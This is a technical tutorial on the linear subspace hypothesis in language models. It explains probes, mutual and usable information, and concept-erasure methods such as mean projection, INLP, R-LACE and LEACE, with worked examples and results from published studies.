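# Linear concept subspaces in language models: what the hypothesis claims and how to identify one

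## What it means for a concept to lie in a linear subspace

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. After *The kids*, a good model gives *walk* a high probability and *walks* a low one, because *The kids walk the dog* is correct English and *The kids walks the dog* is not. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) opens with this pair of sentences and cites a 2019 experiment by Goldberg in which language models almost always picked the grammatical sentence in such pairs. The information that the subject is plural must therefore pass from *kids* to the prediction of the verb. Counting right and wrong choices cannot show where in the model this information is held along the way, because the count covers only the model's inputs and outputs.

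A language model represents text as a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The linear subspace hypothesis claims that everything this list encodes about a property such as singular versus plural lies in a flat slice of the space (a line, a plane, or their counterpart in more dimensions), and that the directions perpendicular to the slice hold everything else. If so, a researcher can use elementary linear algebra to read, delete or swap the property without changing the rest of the text's content. Researchers call such a property a concept and its possible settings concept values. Grammatical number has the values singular and plural, and Guerner and colleagues add a third, "n/a", for words such as *consternation*, to which verbal number does not apply.

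### From text to vector to next word

A language model computes in stages, called layers. Each layer turns the text so far into a vector, an ordered list of d numbers, and passes it on to the next. This vector is the representation, written h. The step from the last layer's representation to a prediction is short. For each word in its vocabulary the model stores another vector of d numbers, and these vectors, stacked as rows, form the output matrix. (Strictly, the entries are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.) The model multiplies h with a word's output vector e(w), coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. The sum, written e(w) · h, is the word's score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

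p(w | text) = exp(e(w) · h) / Σᵥ exp(e(v) · h)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all words v in the vocabulary. A word is likely when its output vector points roughly the same way as h.

An example with d = 2 illustrates a concept that lies in its own subspace. It is modelled on a figure in Guerner and colleagues, but the numbers are invented. The vocabulary has four words, the singular and plural forms of *walk* and *go*. The horizontal coordinate encodes the verb, and the vertical coordinate encodes grammatical number, with plural pointing up. Suppose the model maps *The kids* to h = (1, 2).

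| Next word | Output vector | Score | Probability | Probability once the vertical coordinate of h is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.865 | 0.44 |
| walks | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.016 | 0.44 |
| go | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0.117 | 0.06 |
| goes | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.002 | 0.06 |

The plural forms, *walk* and *go*, have a combined probability of 0.98. Setting the vertical coordinate to zero makes *walk* and *walks* equally likely, and does the same for *go* and *goes*, so the plural is no longer more likely than the singular. This doesn't change the total probability of each verb, which for the two forms of *walk* is 0.88 before and after.

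### Subspaces, projections and probes

A linear subspace is a set of vectors that contains every sum and every multiple of its members. The only subspaces of a plane are the origin, the lines through the origin, and the plane itself. In the example, the vertical axis is the concept subspace, and the horizontal axis is its orthogonal complement, the set of all vectors perpendicular to it.

The operation in the table's last column is an orthogonal projection. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) gives the textbook definition, a symmetric matrix P with P² = P, so applying it again changes nothing. It maps every vector to the closest point in the subspace it projects onto. Here P always projects onto the complement of the concept subspace. It splits a representation h into a remaining part Ph and a concept part (I − P)h, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. For h =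 (1, 2), the remaining part is (1, 0) and the concept part is (0, 2), which add up to h. Replacing h with Ph is the simplest form of concept erasure, which changes representations so that the concept can no longer be read from them.

A concept subspace need not run along a coordinate axis. For any unit vector u, P = I − uuᵀ removes the component along u. With u = (0.6, 0.8), the same h has the concept part (1.32, 1.76) and the remaining part (−0.32, 0.24). For a k-dimensional subspace, P subtracts k such terms from I, one for each of k mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the subspace. Each coordinate of h is the output of one artificial neuron, so a subspace that is not aligned with the axes spreads a concept over many neurons, and a search for "the plural neuron" would miss it.

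The axes of a real model's representation space aren't labelled with concepts, so to find out whether the representations carry a concept, researchers usually train a probe. This is a separate classifier that learns to predict the concept's value from representations of texts where that value is known. A linear probe computes w · h + b, where the vector w and the number b are learned, and predicts "plural" when the result is positive. In the example, w = (0, 1) and b = 0 would work. Other probes are small neural networks, which can learn curved boundaries between the values.

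### Measuring information in bits

Probe accuracy is a rough gauge of how much a representation reveals, and information theory supplies a finer one. The entropy of a concept C measures how uncertain its value is before one has looked at anything:

H(C) = − Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

summed over the concept values c. In a toy distribution that Guerner and colleagues use, 70% of verbs are singular and 30% plural. The entropy is then 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.88 bits, a little less than the 1 bit of a fair coin. The mutual information between C and a representation is the amount by which knowing the representation lowers this uncertainty on average:

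I(C; h) = Σ p(c, h) log₂ [ p(c, h) / (p(c) p(h)) ] = H(C) − H(C | h)

It is zero when the two are independent, and it reaches 0.88 bits here when h settles the number of every verb.

Most cases fall between these extremes. Suppose one coordinate of h takes a low and a high value equally often, and that 90% of verbs are singular when it is low but only 50% when it is high. Overall, 70% of verbs are still singular, so the entropy of verb number is 0.88 bits. Given the coordinate, the remaining entropy is 0.47 bits in the low case and 1 bit in the high case, or 0.73 on average. The coordinate therefore carries 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15 bits, about a sixth of the total. A probe on this coordinate could get no more than 70% of verbs right, the same as answering "singular" every time, so its accuracy would not reveal this information.

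Guerner and colleagues formulate the hypothesis as the claim that a linear subspace of the representation space contains all of the information about the concept. This means that the concept part, (I − P)h, contains as much information about the concept C as the whole representation h does, so I(C; (I − P)h) = I(C; h).

### Where the hypothesis comes from

Guerner and colleagues credit the idea to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which made a more modest claim. That claim concerned word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence around it. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News articles. The difference between its vectors for *man* and *woman* nearly matched the difference between those for *king* and *queen*, and also the difference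 between those for *computer programmer* and *homemaker*. The researchers wanted to remove matches of the last kind and keep the others.

Bolukbasi and colleagues collected ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as *she* and *he*, *mother* and *father*, and *Mary* and *John*, and took the difference vector of each pair. If gender were one constant step through the space, the ten differences would be parallel. They were not, as one would expect, because words have several uses (*man* is also a verb and an exclamation) and because vectors for so many words, learned from a finite collection of articles, are noisy. The researchers therefore applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next most important direction, and so on. One direction accounted for most of the variance, and the drop to the next was much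 steeper than for ten random vectors. They concluded that this direction "largely captures gender". Their method allows for a subspace of k dimensions, and for words that ought to be neutral, such as *nurse*, they subtracted the part of the vector that lies in the subspace. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) similarly reports roughly one important gender direction, with further ones hardly distinguishable from random.

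The 2016 method assumed that the subspace was linear. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) called this assumption the "linear subspace hypothesis" and tested it in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*. They point out that there is no a priori mathematical reason for something as complex as gender bias to occupy a linear subspace. They used a kernel to build a non-linear version of the 2016 method. This version in effect maps the vectors into a much larger space, then finds a linear subspace there and removes it. The removed set can be curved in the original space. If gender occupied a curved region, the non-linear version should have removed more of it than the linear one.

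Kernel removal did little or no better than linear removal. On a standard association test, which compares how close career words and family words are to male and female names, the effect size in the Google News vectors fell from 1.62 to 1.33 with linear removal and to between 1.31 and 1.32 with the kernels. Vargas and Cotterell also trained a non-linear classifier to tell male-leaning from female-leaning words. Its accuracy was 97% on the original vectors, 70% after linear removal, and about 72% after kernel removal. On a second set of embeddings, GloVe, its accuracy was 76% after linear removal, about the same with two of the kernels, and 91% with a third.

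Vargas and Cotterell read this as support for the hypothesis, with the caveat that some other non-linear technique might do better. The comparison shows only that making the subspace non-linear in these particular ways did not help. The classifier worked on a balanced set of words, so guessing would have scored 50%, and its accuracy of 70 to 76% means that a good deal of gender information survived outside the subspace. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) adds that other researchers had by then questioned whether the 2016 method removes bias effectively at all. If the linear and non-linear versions both remove gender information poorly, their similar results are weak evidence about the geometry of the information that remains.

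The hypothesis was nevertheless worded more strongly over time. By 2022, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* described a subspace that "(fully) contains" gender bias information and extended the notion to any concept. Meanwhile, newer models had begun to compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, based on the sentence around it, so it was not obvious that the geometry of fixed word vectors would carry over.

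Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, measured how few dimensions are enough to recover grammatical information from two such models, ELMo, with 1,024 dimensions, and BERT, with 768. They trained linear maps that reduced the representation to different sizes, each together with a small neural network as the probe, and recorded the smallest size at which accuracy came within five percentage points of the best. Depending on the layer, identifying a word's part of speech from 45 tags took 4 to 10 dimensions. Identifying the type of grammatical relation between two words took 3 to 6, and finding which word depends on which took 11 to 21. In BERT's fourth layer, 6 dimensions gave 88% accuracy on part of speech. When they replaced the real tags with arbitrary ones, the probe needed 128 dimensions and reached only 80%, so the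 small subspaces are specific to grammar rather than a general property of the vectors. The subspaces also did not align with individual neurons. When Hernandez and Andreas kept a subset of neurons instead of choosing directions freely, they could reduce BERT's representation only to about 512 dimensions before accuracy on part of speech suffered, although their step-by-step search may have missed a smaller set.

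The experiment shows that the information lies in a linear subspace, but not that it is arranged linearly within it, because the probe applied after the linear map was a neural network. Linear probes did slightly worse, so Hernandez and Andreas infer that the subspaces have some non-linear structure. Both models predate 2020, but later work has found linear structure for many concepts in larger models. A table in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists gender and plurality as linearly represented in the last layer of Llama 2 7B. It lists days of the week and a few other concepts as having circular or other non-linear representations.

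### Claims that travel under one name

Much of the disagreement about linearity comes from people testing different claims. The best-known slogan, from a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues on how networks pack many features into few neurons, is that models represent features as directions. A direction is one-dimensional, but a linear subspace can have more dimensions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, stress that a two-dimensional encoding with no single decisive direction is compatible with linearity. One line can separate singular from plural, but three values may need a plane, so Guerner and colleagues give a concept one dimension fewer than it has values. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* represents a concept with several categories as a polytope, a many-cornered solid, which also takes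 more than one direction. Evidence that a concept needs more than one direction is therefore evidence against the slogan, but not against the hypothesis that the concept lies in a linear subspace.

The subspace hypothesis claims that a concept's subspace contains all the information about that concept. The linear representation hypothesis concerns how many concepts have linear directions. Lee and colleagues discuss a strong version, on which every feature a network uses has one, and a weak version, on which some do. A concept can easily satisfy the weak version without satisfying the subspace hypothesis. Most of the evidence so far concerns whether a subspace is sufficient, meaning that a probe does nearly as well with the concept part as with the whole representation. Whether the complement also contains information about the concept is a separate question. If a model stored the plural twice,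 along two perpendicular lines, each line would contain all the information about number, and so would its complement. Erasing one line would leave that information intact in the other. Either line would be a sufficient subspace and satisfy the equation given earlier, but it would be useless for the purposes that made people want a concept subspace. Hernandez and Andreas's experiment searched for the smallest sufficient subspace, so it did not look for second copies.

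The line a probe reads can also differ from the line along which a concept shifts the representation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the two with an example of texts about cats and texts with a happy tone. Suppose "cat" adds the vector (1, 0) to the representation and "happy" adds (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) then detects "cat" perfectly, since it gives 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy one, and a probe with weights (0, 1) does the same for "happy". But a perfect probe can still give the wrong subspace for erasure, as the cat probe does here. Projecting out its line moves the representation of a text that is only about cats from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so the happy probe gives 0.5 instead of 0. Projecting out the line through (1, 0) removes "cat" and leaves "happy" fully readable.

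Garg and colleagues prove that storing features takes more neurons when each feature must be readable by a linear probe than when the decoder may be non-linear. If at most k of m features are active in any one text, the number of neurons needed grows roughly with the square of k in the linear case and roughly in proportion to k in the non-linear case. Yao and colleagues make a more general point. A probe's weights and a shift in the representation are both lists of d numbers, but stretching or shearing the space changes them differently, and converting one into the other requires choosing how to measure angles.

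A probe can read a concept from a model's representations even if the model doesn't use it. For example, a model could record the plural perfectly along a direction perpendicular to every output vector. A probe would find it, but it would have no effect on any word's score. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, from text to vector, from its use, from vector to output. Probing gives evidence only about formation. Studying use requires an intervention, in which one replaces part of a representation and observes how the predictions change.

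Hernandez and Andreas ran a small experiment on BERT, which predicts a masked word from the words on both sides. They gave it sentences such as *The author that the senators hurt is okay* with the subject or the verb masked, and removed from its final representation either a 3-dimensional subspace that distinguishes kinds of verb or a 4-dimensional one that distinguishes kinds of noun. Removing the verb subspace weakened BERT's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject but hardly changed its choice of subject noun. When they removed the noun subspace instead, the choice of noun was affected and the verb form hardly changed. BERT still predicted verbs where they belong, with their total probability in that slot going from 0.54 to 0.50. This is fairly direct evidence that BERT used the subspaces, although the test included only three groups of 13 sentences, each in four variants.

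Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, similarly sort the meanings of "linear" into three senses. In the subspace sense, the step from *man* to *woman* is parallel to the step from *king* to *queen*. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can predict, for example, whether the output will be English or French. In the intervention sense, adding a fixed "male to female" vector to the representation of *He is the* changes the prediction from *king* to *queen*. Park and colleagues observe that it is not clear at the outset how these senses relate, and they propose connecting them through the causal inner product, a special way of measuring angles. Their "subspace" is also narrower than the one in the linear subspace hypothesis, because it is defined by the differences between matched pairs of words and need not contain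 all the information about the concept. In practice, a representation can also be linear in one sense but not another. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), on image models, notes that a probe may separate the values of a concept even though no consistent direction leads from one value to another.

### Why a test has to fix model, layer, concept and data

The claim that "concepts lie in linear subspaces" is too loose to test, because any counterexample can be dismissed as not one of the concepts meant. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity becomes testable only when it specifies the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data. Findings in their survey show how much the last three affect results. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square holds a black or a white piece reached 62 to 75%. Redefining the concept as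 whether the piece belongs to the current player or the opponent raised this to 99%. In a model with 28 layers, probes for traits such as truthfulness and refusal worked best at the 15th layer. GloVe embeddings solved 75% of the word analogies in one test collection and under 30% in a larger one. The choice of model also matters because each new model has its own representation space, so a result for one may not hold for another with different training data or a different architecture.

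Their proposed definition turns these dependencies into variables. One fixes a model M, a location l in it, a distribution D of input texts, and a specification of the concept. The specification consists of the set of possible values, a function y(x) that gives the right value for each text x, a loss ℓ that penalizes wrong answers, and a tolerance ε. With h(x) for the representation of x at location l, the concept is linearly represented there if a matrix W and a vector b exist such that

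E [ ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ] ≤ ε

where E is the average over texts drawn from D. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the condition means that some linear probe makes errors on at most a share ε of the texts. For use, the definition requires a specified intervention on h(x) as well, and the model's output has to change in the way that a corresponding change of the concept would predict.

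Part-of-speech tagging illustrates the definition. Let M be BERT, l its eighth layer, D the newspaper text of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-labelled sentences, and the concept the 45 part-of-speech tags. Hernandez and Andreas trained a linear probe on the full representation in this setting, and it was right 91% of the time, an average loss of 0.09. The concept is therefore linearly represented at a tolerance of 0.10. At a tolerance of 0.05, this probe does not show that it is, though a better one might. The conclusion depends on the tolerance someone chooses. The definition has the advantage of making that choice explicit, while informal claims about linearity leave it unstated.

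The inequality is weaker than the linear subspace hypothesis in one respect. With 45 tags, W uses at most 45 of the 768 dimensions, and the inequality holds whether the other dimensions contain no information about the part of speech or a complete second copy of it. Testing whether the subspace contains all the information therefore also requires examining the remaining part Ph, which requires a candidate for P.

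## Computing a candidate subspace from labelled examples

To find a candidate for P, a researcher collects texts with known concept values, for example sentences labelled singular or plural, and records the model's representation of each text at a chosen layer. Texts with the same concept value form a class. Four methods turn these vectors and labels into a subspace: the difference of class means, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE) and least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). All four aim for what *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) called linear guarding, which means that once the subspace is removed, no linear probe should predict the label better than a guess made without the representation.

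### When no linear probe beats a constant guess

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear guarding comes down to a condition one can check by averaging. Write the label as a vector z with one entry per concept value, 1 for the value that the text has and 0 for the others. Then these three statements are either all true or all false:

- No linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss one uses.
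- Every class has the same mean representation.
- Every coordinate of h has zero covariance with every entry of z.

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. A loss is convex if the loss at an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes, is convex.

The proof replaces each representation with the mean of its class. A linear probe's prediction at the class mean is the average of its predictions for the class, so when the loss is convex, this replacement can't increase the expected loss. If all class means are equal, every text moves to the same point, where the probe can only make a constant guess. The probe's loss on the real data is therefore at least that of a constant guess. For the converse, Belrose and colleagues take a constant guess that is optimal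 for cross-entropy and set the derivatives of the loss to zero, which forces the class means to be equal. Equal class means are equivalent to zero covariance between the representations and the class labels, because the covariance of a coordinate with the entry for one class is the share of texts in that class times the gap between the class mean and the overall mean.

A linear map P guards the concept exactly when PS = 0, where S is the matrix of covariances between h and z. Erasure therefore requires P to send the differences between the class means to zero, but doesn't otherwise constrain P.

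The restriction to convex losses matters because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 for singular verbs, but for plural verbs it is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both means are 0, and a probe trained with cross-entropy gives the coordinate zero weight. But the rule "plural if above 0.5" classifies every singular verb and three quarters of the plural ones correctly, which is 87.5% accuracy if the two are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the same caveat for AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other. In this example the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for chance.

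### Class means and repeated probes

The simplest method removes the direction of the difference between the two class means. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) call it mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. It averages the representations in each class, subtracts one average from the other, scales the result to a unit vector w, and sets P = I − wwᵀ. For a concept with n values, it takes n − 1 such steps. The method takes little more computation than adding up the vectors, and it makes the class means equal, so the theorem guarantees linear guarding for convex losses.

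Haghighatkhah and colleagues judge erasure by the number of misclassified points instead, and note that a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its class, as the −3 does above. Their variant replaces the mean with a many-dimensional median, and they prove that, in the worst case, no single projection does better by more than a constant factor. Computing that median takes too much computation in hundreds of dimensions, so they recommend the mean in practice.

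INLP, the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, starts from a probe. It begins with P = I and repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the projected representations Ph, which gives a weight vector θ.
2. Remove the line through θ by replacing P with P(I − θθᵀ/θᵀθ).

The loop ends when a new classifier does no better than one that always predicts the most common class. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the classifiers' weight vectors are perpendicular to each other and that the final P is a projection onto the subspace perpendicular to all of them. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

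A small example shows why INLP usually needs many rounds. The representations h = (x₁, x₂) have mean zero, and their coordinates each have variance 1 and have covariance 0.5 with each other. Half of the texts are singular and half plural. We label them −2 and +2 respectively, so that the covariance between h and the label equals the difference of the class means. Let that covariance be (0, 1). The class means are then (0, −0.5) for singular and (0, 0.5) for plural. Mean projection removes the vertical line and maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0).

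A least-squares probe on the same data has weights proportional to (−1, 2). Although x₁ alone carries no information about number, the probe uses it to cancel the part of x₂ that is unrelated to number. INLP therefore removes the line through (−1, 2) and keeps the line through (2, 1). Plural texts still have a higher average than singular ones along that line, so a second probe can still detect number. The second round removes the remaining dimension, which leaves every text at the origin. As with the cat probe in the previous section, the line used to read the concept differs from the line along which the concept shifts the representation, and INLP removes the line used for reading.

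INLP can remove more directions than are needed to erase a concept. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of it on GloVe vectors for words labelled male-biased, female-biased or neutral. A linear classifier's accuracy in telling the two genders apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, and they concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace. Two years later, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* reported that removing one well-chosen direction from GloVe brought accuracy to almost 50%, while INLP had not done so after removing 20.

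Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated several of the 2020 experiments with mean projection. With three equally large classes, and therefore two projections, it reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 34.1%, against 34.9% for INLP and 33% for guessing. INLP did better on some other measures, such as the correlation between word-vector similarities and human judgements (0.489 against 0.373). But the researchers got the same improvement when they followed mean projection with projections along random directions, so INLP's later rounds changed the vectors in ways that had little to do with gender.

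### R-LACE and LEACE

R-LACE searches directly for the projection that leaves the best probe worst off. It sets a probe θ against a projection P:

min over θ, max over P of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPhₙ)

Here yₙ is the label of the n-th text and ℓ is the probe's loss. P ranges over the orthogonal projections that remove k dimensions, and the researcher chooses k. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* recommends the smallest k that maximizes the loss. For linear regression, a formula gives the exact solution, which removes the direction of the covariance between representation and label. For classification there is no formula, and the set of projections is hard to search because a weighted average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore enlarges the set to all symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. It then alternates between a gradient step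 on θ that lowers the loss, a gradient step on P that raises it, and a step that returns P to the enlarged set.

The same paper compared R-LACE with INLP on BERT representations of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. The table gives accuracy in percent. Always guessing the more common gender gives an accuracy of 53.5%.

| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
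|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8 | 77.3 |

INLP's first direction made almost no difference to gender, and its hundred directions together cost seven points of profession accuracy.

INLP and R-LACE both define success by what a trained predictor can still do, whereas LEACE defines it by covariance, a contrast drawn in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026). By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, the two definitions agree for linear probes and convex losses. LEACE then asks which of all the maps with PS = 0 changes the representations least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. The answer is a formula:

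r(h) = h − W⁺ Π W (h − μ)

where μ is the mean representation and W is the whitening map, which rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. If Σ is the covariance matrix of h, then W = (Σ^{1/2})⁺. The sign ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, an inverse that leaves out directions in which the data do not vary. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WS. In words, LEACE centres and whitens h, picks out the part that covaries with the label, undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result. The formula needs no training loop, and one can update the averages in it text by text without storing the representations. On the biographies data it ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE.

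With two classes and an invertible Σ, the formula becomes easier to read. Let s be the covariance of h with the label:

r(h) = h − s · [ sᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / sᵀΣ⁻¹s ]

The vector Σ⁻¹s contains the weights of the least-squares probe. LEACE uses these weights to measure the concept, then subtracts it along the line through the class means. In the example, s = (0, 1) and Σ⁻¹s = (−2/3, 4/3). The fraction equals x₂ − 0.5x₁, and subtracting it from the second coordinate maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0.5x₁).

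| Method | Result for (x₁, x₂) | Covariance with the label | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | (x₁, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| INLP, one round | (0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂, 0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (x₁, 0.5x₁) | (0, 0) | 0.75 |

LEACE's map is an oblique projection. When the target subspace is fixed in advance, an orthogonal projection moves each point as little as possible, which is why earlier papers required one. But the condition PS = 0 fixes only which directions the map sends to zero and leaves open where the points land. Since x₁ correlates with x₂ but carries no information about number, LEACE can use it to reconstruct part of the x₂ that erasure removes. The best reconstruction is 0.5x₁, so the points land on a slanted line instead of the horizontal axis. If the two coordinates were uncorrelated, there would be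 nothing to reconstruct, and LEACE would give (x₁, 0), as the orthogonal projection does.

The rebuilding can matter a lot. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, a model from 2023, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection that removes the same directions. Removing random subspaces of equal size left the loss at 0.69. Using the orthogonal projection alone would therefore have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. However, LEACE's slanted projection can lengthen vectors, and at some layers they grew until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues dealt with this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection.

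For a concept with two values, mean projection, LEACE and R-LACE with k = 1 identify the same candidate subspace, up to errors in estimation and training. LEACE always subtracts a vector along the directions in which the class means differ, and mean projection removes those same directions. With two classes, these directions form a single line. An orthogonal projection that removes only one line and satisfies PS = 0 must remove that line, so a perfectly trained R-LACE with k = 1 finds it too. LEACE differs from the other two in what it leaves behind, and INLP returns a larger subspace.

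### What a probe score measures

Researchers have mostly judged a candidate by training a fresh probe after the erasure and reporting its accuracy. A more refined score is V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced as a version of mutual information for observers with limited means. One first picks a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f turns a representation into probabilities for the concept values. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any member of the family achieves:

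H_V(C | h) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(c | h) ]

The V-information is the reduction compared with predictors that do not see h:

I_V(h → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | h)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, the two can differ. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, although no computation can increase mutual information. Usable information depends on V, but it is much easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate between high-dimensional variables. Xu and colleagues prove error bounds for estimates of usable information from a finite sample when V is simple enough.

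The choice of probe family matters even when representations aren't encrypted. Suppose half of the verbs are singular and have the value 0 on some coordinate, while the other half are plural and have −1 or +1 equally often. The class means are equal, so linear probes get 0 bits of information about number. A family that includes the rule "plural unless the coordinate is 0" gets the full 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a strongly non-linear encoding can have high mutual information with a concept but low V-information.

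After INLP had reduced linear accuracy for gender on GloVe vectors to chance, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same vectors, and it recovered gender 85.0% of the time. The figure was 81.6% after mean projection and above 90% after R-LACE. Chance-level linear accuracy therefore shows only that a linear probe can't find the concept, not that the complement is free of it, as the linear subspace hypothesis requires. We discuss later whether the remaining information reflects a curved encoding or a badly chosen subspace, along with non-linear erasure.

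Probe scores also can't show which encoding the model uses. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which one BERT uses. They took sentences from Wikipedia in which a verb has to agree with its subject, such as *The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies*. BERT passes if, with the verb masked, it gives *goes* a higher probability than *go*. For each of BERT's 12 layers, they measured the V-information about number available to linear probes, separately for nouns, verbs and masked verbs, and for a mixture of these. They then removed the linear encoding with INLP and checked whether later layers still contained information about number and whether BERT still passed.

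V-information was close to its maximum in every layer for nouns, verbs and the mixture, so the probes eliminated nearly 100% of the uncertainty about number. This score alone therefore doesn't distinguish between layers or show whether nouns and verbs share a single encoding. Experiments that removed the subspaces indicated that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number for agreement, that number is encoded in separate subspaces for nouns and verbs, and that the information passes from the noun to its verb between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other words in the sentence.

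These results come from older models and methods. A drop in performance after INLP may come from losing the concept or from losing whatever else INLP removes. Belrose and colleagues later showed how much this extra removal can matter, using 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The largest effect on BERT's predictions was at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. This objection applies less to Lasri and colleagues' result, because INLP removes only one dimension per round for grammatical number, but the experiment would be worth repeating with LEACE.

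### A correctness direction in newer models

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied larger models, with answer correctness as the concept. They gave 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question came with correct and incorrect answers, and they used the last token's representation as the input to a linear probe. They then erased the correctness direction from five of the models with R-LACE. The table gives AUC, and the scores before erasure come from the main probing experiment.

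| Model | Probe before erasure | After R-LACE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.50 |

All five fell to chance. With INLP, detection got worse step by step, and the first direction caused the largest single drop, whereas it hardly mattered in the BERT biographies.

Cho and colleagues warn that the success of R-LACE does not show that correctness is one-dimensional in these models. Removing one direction is always enough to defeat linear probes for a concept with two values, so the result is compatible with a mechanism that uses one dimension or eight. When they limited probes to subspaces of different sizes, accuracy peaked at 2 to 8 dimensions in all 11 models. Using a method that learns subspaces through interventions, they estimated 5 or fewer dimensions in the five models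 they tried it on.

They also assigned each answer to the nearer of two class means within a small subspace fitted to the labels, and this came within 0.02 AUC of a trained probe. In GPT-2, the method reached an AUC of 0.69 with only 25 labelled examples, about 90% of its AUC with the full data. This would be expected if correctness mostly shifts the mean, since estimating a mean takes fewer examples than estimating a boundary between classes.

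However, the direction depends heavily on the data. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets, depending on the model. They did worse than chance on HaluEval, which has a different format, although probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were almost perpendicular. A direction computed from TruthfulQA is therefore a candidate for correctness on TruthfulQA, not for correctness in general. Training on several sets at once improved transfer considerably on the instruction-tuned models.

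### Splitting the space without labels

All these methods find only what someone has labelled. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) tries to split the whole space into subspaces using the representations alone. Huang and Hahn start from the observation that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, if the previous word is *the*, it is no other word, and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob. A model can fit such features into one small subspace because it never has to represent two of them together. Features that occur together need more separation, so different groups of mutually exclusive features should end up in perpendicular subspaces.

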